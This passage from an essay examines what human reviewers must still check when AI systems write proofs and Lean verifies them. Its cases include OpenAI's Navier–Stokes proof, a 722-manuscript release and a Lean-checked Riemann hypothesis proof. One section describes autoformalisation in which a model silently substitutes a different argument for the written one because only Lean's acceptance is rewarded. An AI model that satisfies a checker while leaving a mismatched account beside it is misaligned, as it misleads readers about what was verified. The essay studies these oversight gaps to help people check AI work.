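Even a perfect debate ends with a step that somebody has to judge. A critic could point a reviewer to the missing "almost" in one of the First Proof solutions, and she might still accept the line if she did not know the theorem. She must also decide which of a critic's complaints are real, and even when a solution is clearly written, she has to notice when the equation does not match the words.

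The judge also has to decide how far to trust the critics and debaters. A critic built on the same model as the author may share its errors and fail to flag a false lemma, and two debaters may both rely on that lemma without disputing it.

A human judge's own habits can still make a critic less useful to her. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of oversight methods, found that people are hard to help when they can see the output of an AI system they know is usually right. An organisation that already plants errors can test whether a critic helps its reviewers by providing the critic for only some of the arguments and comparing the results.

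## What people must still check when a computer checks the proof

Critics and debaters leave the reviewer to judge the doubtful step, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step for her if somebody has written the proof in its formal language. AI systems now do much of this writing, and some of their proofs run to millions of lines that nobody will read in full. The reviewer has far less to check than before, but an error in the part she must still check can make the computer's verification worthless.

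### How a proof assistant works

An author gives Lean a formal statement and a formal proof of it. Slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, use the statement that the square of an odd number is odd. Lean first needs a definition of "odd", and the slides define a whole number n as odd if

∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

which means that there is some whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. The author must show that n² has the same form. Lean displays what the author already knows and what is left to prove, and the author makes one move at a time, a little like playing a computer game. Here it is enough to multiply out:

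n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

Lean expands a proof into elementary logical steps, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether the author is careful, dishonest or a language model.

Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents completed the formalisation in eleven days, producing 13 million lines of code. This is called autoformalisation: an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics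 from the result.

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have three things to check:

- Whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means.
- Whether the proof is complete. An author can write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an axiom, which is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. This is the easiest check, because software can list both. When OpenAI published Lean proofs for ten open problems in August 2026, its repository reported a "sorry" count of zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).
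- Whether the argument in the accompanying paper is the one that Lean checked.

A wrong statement can be hard to notice because its proof may be valid. If someone mistypes the definition of "odd" as n = k + 1, every positive number becomes "odd". Lean will still accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", since the square of a positive number is positive.

Definitions can also go wrong without a typing error. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces:

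V − E + F = 2

A computer checking a proof takes the definitions as given, so the person reviewing a formal definition has to think of the cases it gets wrong. Euler proposed that in any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had not thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians argued for about a century over the right definition of a polyhedron.

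Large formalization projects find many gaps and errors in formal statements. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the translation of a theorem about quantum computation into a form a computer can check. It includes 25 notes on gaps and a history of repairs to the formal statements. The team also used an AI system to compare those statements with the original paper.

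### A correct Lean proof of a faulty argument

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with school algebra. Their theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and the written proof they started from claims that the left-hand side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², in which neither factor is ever negative for such x. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the supposed factorisation is −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

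They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof. The model returned a correct proof that uses the true factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the theorem holds. A reader who sees the written proof beside the words "verified in Lean" might reasonably believe the false factorisation and reuse it.

The model also replaced a correct argument. The theorem was that if a square table of numbers A is symmetric about its diagonal, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that the entries off the diagonal become zero. The Lean proof skips this step and adds up squares directly. For example, if A is a two-by-two table with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the sum is a² + 2b² + c².

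These substitutions are a natural result of how autoformalisation often works. The AI system uses the written proof as a guide, submits a version to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The process doesn't reward staying close to the original, and if the original contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it. This is good for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

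### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. It published a long paper and a version of the proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

One difference concerns an equation of the form Nφ = F, where F is known, N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. Write ‖G‖(r) for the largest size that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r can reach. The two versions then limit the solution φ as follows:

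Paper: ‖φ‖(m) ≤ C × ‖F‖(m + 4)

Lean: ‖φ‖(m) ≤ K × ‖F‖(m + 5)

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m. The paper's estimate controls φ and its first two derivatives using F and its first six derivatives. The Lean estimate is weaker because it also requires the seventh derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each version adds up waves. A smooth function on a repeating square is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. Each derivative of F that we can control makes the limit on the high-frequency waves tighter by one power of the frequency. Taking m derivatives of φ loses m of those powers, and undoing N loses one more. If we start with m + 4, three powers remain, and the sum to bound is

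Σ 1 / (1 + |k|)³

The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the total is finite. The Lean proof starts with m + 5 and has a fourth power to spare. This sketch suggests that the paper's estimate is true as written, but the reason to believe it is the paper's argument, which Lean did not check.

The researchers also examined an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean version uses a substantially different argument from the paper's and reaches a different bound, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

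None of this shows that OpenAI's theorem is false or that its paper contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. That seems right, mainly for readers who want to use one of the paper's intermediate estimates in their own work. In OpenAI's defence, it promises in its repository formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which is less than a line-by-line translation, but a reader could easily take that phrase to include the lemmas.

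Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is even harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it does not rule out translating an ordinary paper. GPT-6 Astra itself found the four-against-five mismatch in less than four minutes when the researchers told it which lemma worried them. Confirming such a finding by hand takes much longer, but the model points to the relevant lines.

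Authors can make it easier to compare a paper with its formal proof. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) has a Lean repository that matches each numbered statement and proof step to its formal version and lists the differences in form. AI systems found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the author says which parts he read and checked himself.

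### Whether it was the right problem

Another dispute about the same proof concerns the choice of problem rather than its translation. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling the Navier–Stokes problem. Its official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, includes an option "C" that allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on this option. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that most experts were thinking of a fluid with no such force.

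Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method behind the proof, replies that all real fluids are under some outside force, so it makes sense to include one. But gravity would not be enough for this proof, which needs a contrived force unlike anything in nature. In September 2026, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the prize problem settled but the main problem still open.

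Lean cannot resolve this disagreement, because a formal statement can match the official problem exactly and still not be the question that interested people. Mathematicians who care about the unforced problem should object to the headline "AI solves Navier–Stokes", and they don't need to look for a bad step in the proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts. According to DeMillo and Lipton, the manuscripts claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics, and Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. That leaves 560 for people to check without Lean. The First Proof project used thirty referees to grade 39 solutions, and at that rate the whole release would need more than 550 referees.

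DeMillo and Lipton report that OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors. The reference list of *ProofStudio* (2026) includes a repository update dated 7 October, one day after the release. Mehta counts 719 manuscripts instead of 722 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Withdrawals might explain the difference, although he doesn't say so. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in the results without formal proofs (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

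DeMillo and Lipton treat the withdrawals as evidence that the whole automated process is fragile, but they don't say whether any withdrawn manuscripts were among the 162. If all of them came from the other 560, the withdrawals would instead support checking proofs by machine.

Their complaint about attention is stronger, because when everything is published, other people have to work out which results are worth having. Even for the 162, someone has to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

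People must also check whether a result is new, because a proof can pass every formal check and still rely for its main idea on work it does not cite. OpenAI published ten solutions in August, all with complete Lean proofs, and said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without proper credit.

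### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

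On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He published the proof only as Lean code, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) counts as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A machine-written draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at twenty pages a day would take 34 years. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

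The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), goes through four criteria from a blog post published nine days earlier.

| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined |
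| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version, and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The answer about the formal statement is especially reassuring because Mathlib's version existed before this proof did, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make their task easier. The statement is also short. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) A number theorist can judge this statement in a minute, although checking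 the definition of the zeta function takes longer.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of further checks. He confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Head Topics, he also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement had been subtly wrong, some of these derivations would probably have failed. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another took just over three.

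Reports differ on how much Alpöge proved. Hindustan Times wrote that, according to him, the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The formal proof includes a generalisation, but as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains, it covers only the Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" to mean this version, but sometimes use it for much wider families of functions that the proof does not cover.

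By 22 November the proof had passed every completed check. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few of Sutherland's additional checks were still running, including his own run of Lean's standard kernel on the full exported proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize, so the listing was not evidence that anyone had found a fault.

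According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard told the *New York Times* while the checks were under way that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right. A lone human referee could hardly justify that much confidence after finding no error in 250,000 pages.

### Who checks the checker

Maynard's remaining doubt may have been partly about the software. Lean has had bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes one that made a bogus proof appear checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. DeMillo and Lipton say Lean had also accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers.

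Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual safeguard against kernel bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This safeguard depends on the versions being independent of each other, as human reviewers must be. According to DeMillo and Lipton, a separate checker called nanoda also missed the false disproof because it shared some of the design of Lean's kernel.

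Nanoda was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof that cannot run code, so a malicious program hidden in the original files could not have interfered. The proofs about the checkers also need checking, but the range of possible faults is now much narrower, and an error would have to get past several different programs.

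### Proof as a social process

DeMillo and Lipton have a deeper objection, which they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979 in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people have read its proof, criticised it, simplified it and used it elsewhere. Their 2026 paper applies this view to AI-written proofs, roughly as follows:

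1. A proof is valuable because it explains why a theorem is true and gives people ideas that they can use on other problems.
2. A Lean check of an unreadable proof supplies one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".
3. Mathematicians have limited attention, and sorting through unreadable proofs uses it up.
4. They therefore have no duty to examine such proofs, which become part of mathematics only when somebody has explained them.

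The argument is persuasive where it concerns understanding. Alpöge seems to agree with some of it, since he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He intends to learn that argument and write it up properly.

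DeMillo and Lipton's argument is much weaker about truth. They measure Lean against the absolute certainty that its website advertises, but an editor has to measure it against human referees. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, and referees routinely pass papers with mistakes. A prover's yes-or-no verdict is very useful if it is almost always right. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are hard to reconcile with this prediction.

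That single bit can also be useful before anybody understands the proof. Mathematicians have proved many results assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those that assume only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold unconditionally. DeMillo and Lipton reply, correctly, that nobody goes through the literature deleting the word "if", and that a conditional theorem was valid all along, but somebody who needs the theorem's conclusion will still want to know whether the condition holds.

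Checking and understanding can also support each other. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way through the jungle of the proof. A person had written the original argument and could explain it, but nobody can yet explain all of Alpöge's.

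DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and answer questions from the floor. This would be a good test of whether anybody at the company understands the result, but a poor way to look for errors, because an audience cannot check millions of lines, or even the paper on Navier–Stokes, during a talk.

### The Leiden Declaration

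Mathematicians had tried to agree on rules before most of these announcements. A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, and it has the support of the International Mathematical Union and more than 2,600 signatories. The declaration warns that AI systems can produce plausible but incorrect arguments, and that formal proofs carry a similar risk because somebody has to translate between the computer's concepts and people's.

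The Declaration asks individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, cite earlier work precisely, and supply formal proofs where feasible. Only the human authors are responsible for correctness, even if an AI system found the proof. Mathematical organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, which a press release or blog post cannot replace. They might also require a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate, or an outside review before submission.

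Its demands on governments and companies are broader. Governments should consult experts instead of relying on company announcements, regulate the AI industry, and pay for public computing facilities. Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another and let employees speak openly about company policy.

Requiring a person to describe the central argument would help with several of the problems in this section. An author who had to describe the Navier–Stokes paper's argument would probably have noticed that the Lean proof handled the pressure differently. But the requirement is hard to apply to a proof that nobody understands. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, complains that the declaration hardly covers proofs beyond human comprehension, and imagines that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be ten billion lines long.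 Alpöge's proof is much shorter and may yet become readable. Until it does, he can take responsibility for releasing the files and for describing honestly what he does not understand, but he depends on the same software as everybody else for the correctness of Claude's part.

The Declaration says that preserving the values of mathematics may be worth a delay in results. On that view, Alpöge should perhaps have spent a few years writing an explanation before he announced anything. During that time, other mathematicians could not have checked the proof, used it or helped to explain it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft explanation of the proof's methods within two days, according to unwire.hk.

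### Assumptions about the world

Pure mathematics suits a proof assistant such as Lean because the theorem is the whole claim. A statistical argument also makes a claim about patients, machines or suspects, and Lean can check only whether the argument's conclusions follow from its assumptions.

Suppose a power station has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. An engineer assumes that the failures are independent and calculates that both pumps will fail on the same day with probability

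1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Lean can confirm that the engineer's figure of 1 in a million for both pumps failing on the same day is correct if the failures are independent. The formal statement would list independence as a hypothesis, an improvement on the trial in *People v. Collins*. But somebody has to look at the wiring to find out whether both pumps depend on one power supply. If they do, and that supply fails one day in 10,000, the true probability is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the engineer's figure.

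Adding the missing fact to the formal statement could make its hypotheses contradict each other. If the engineer adds a hypothesis about the shared power supply but forgets to delete the one that says the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail would have to be exactly one in a million and also at least one in 10,000. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the pumps never fail. A search for "sorry" or extra axioms would find nothing wrong, because the contradiction is in the theorem's own hypotheses. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for one example in which all the hypotheses are true at once.

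*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI system that uses Lean to check the rules by which networked computers agree on shared data. Such a proof covers everything that can happen in the formal model, but it doesn't show that the model matches the real system. Software engineers can at least compare the model with the program's code. For a clinical trial, Lean could confirm that a formula gives the right p-value if the staff assigned patients to treatments at random, but a reviewer can find out whether they did only from the trial's records and the people who ran it.
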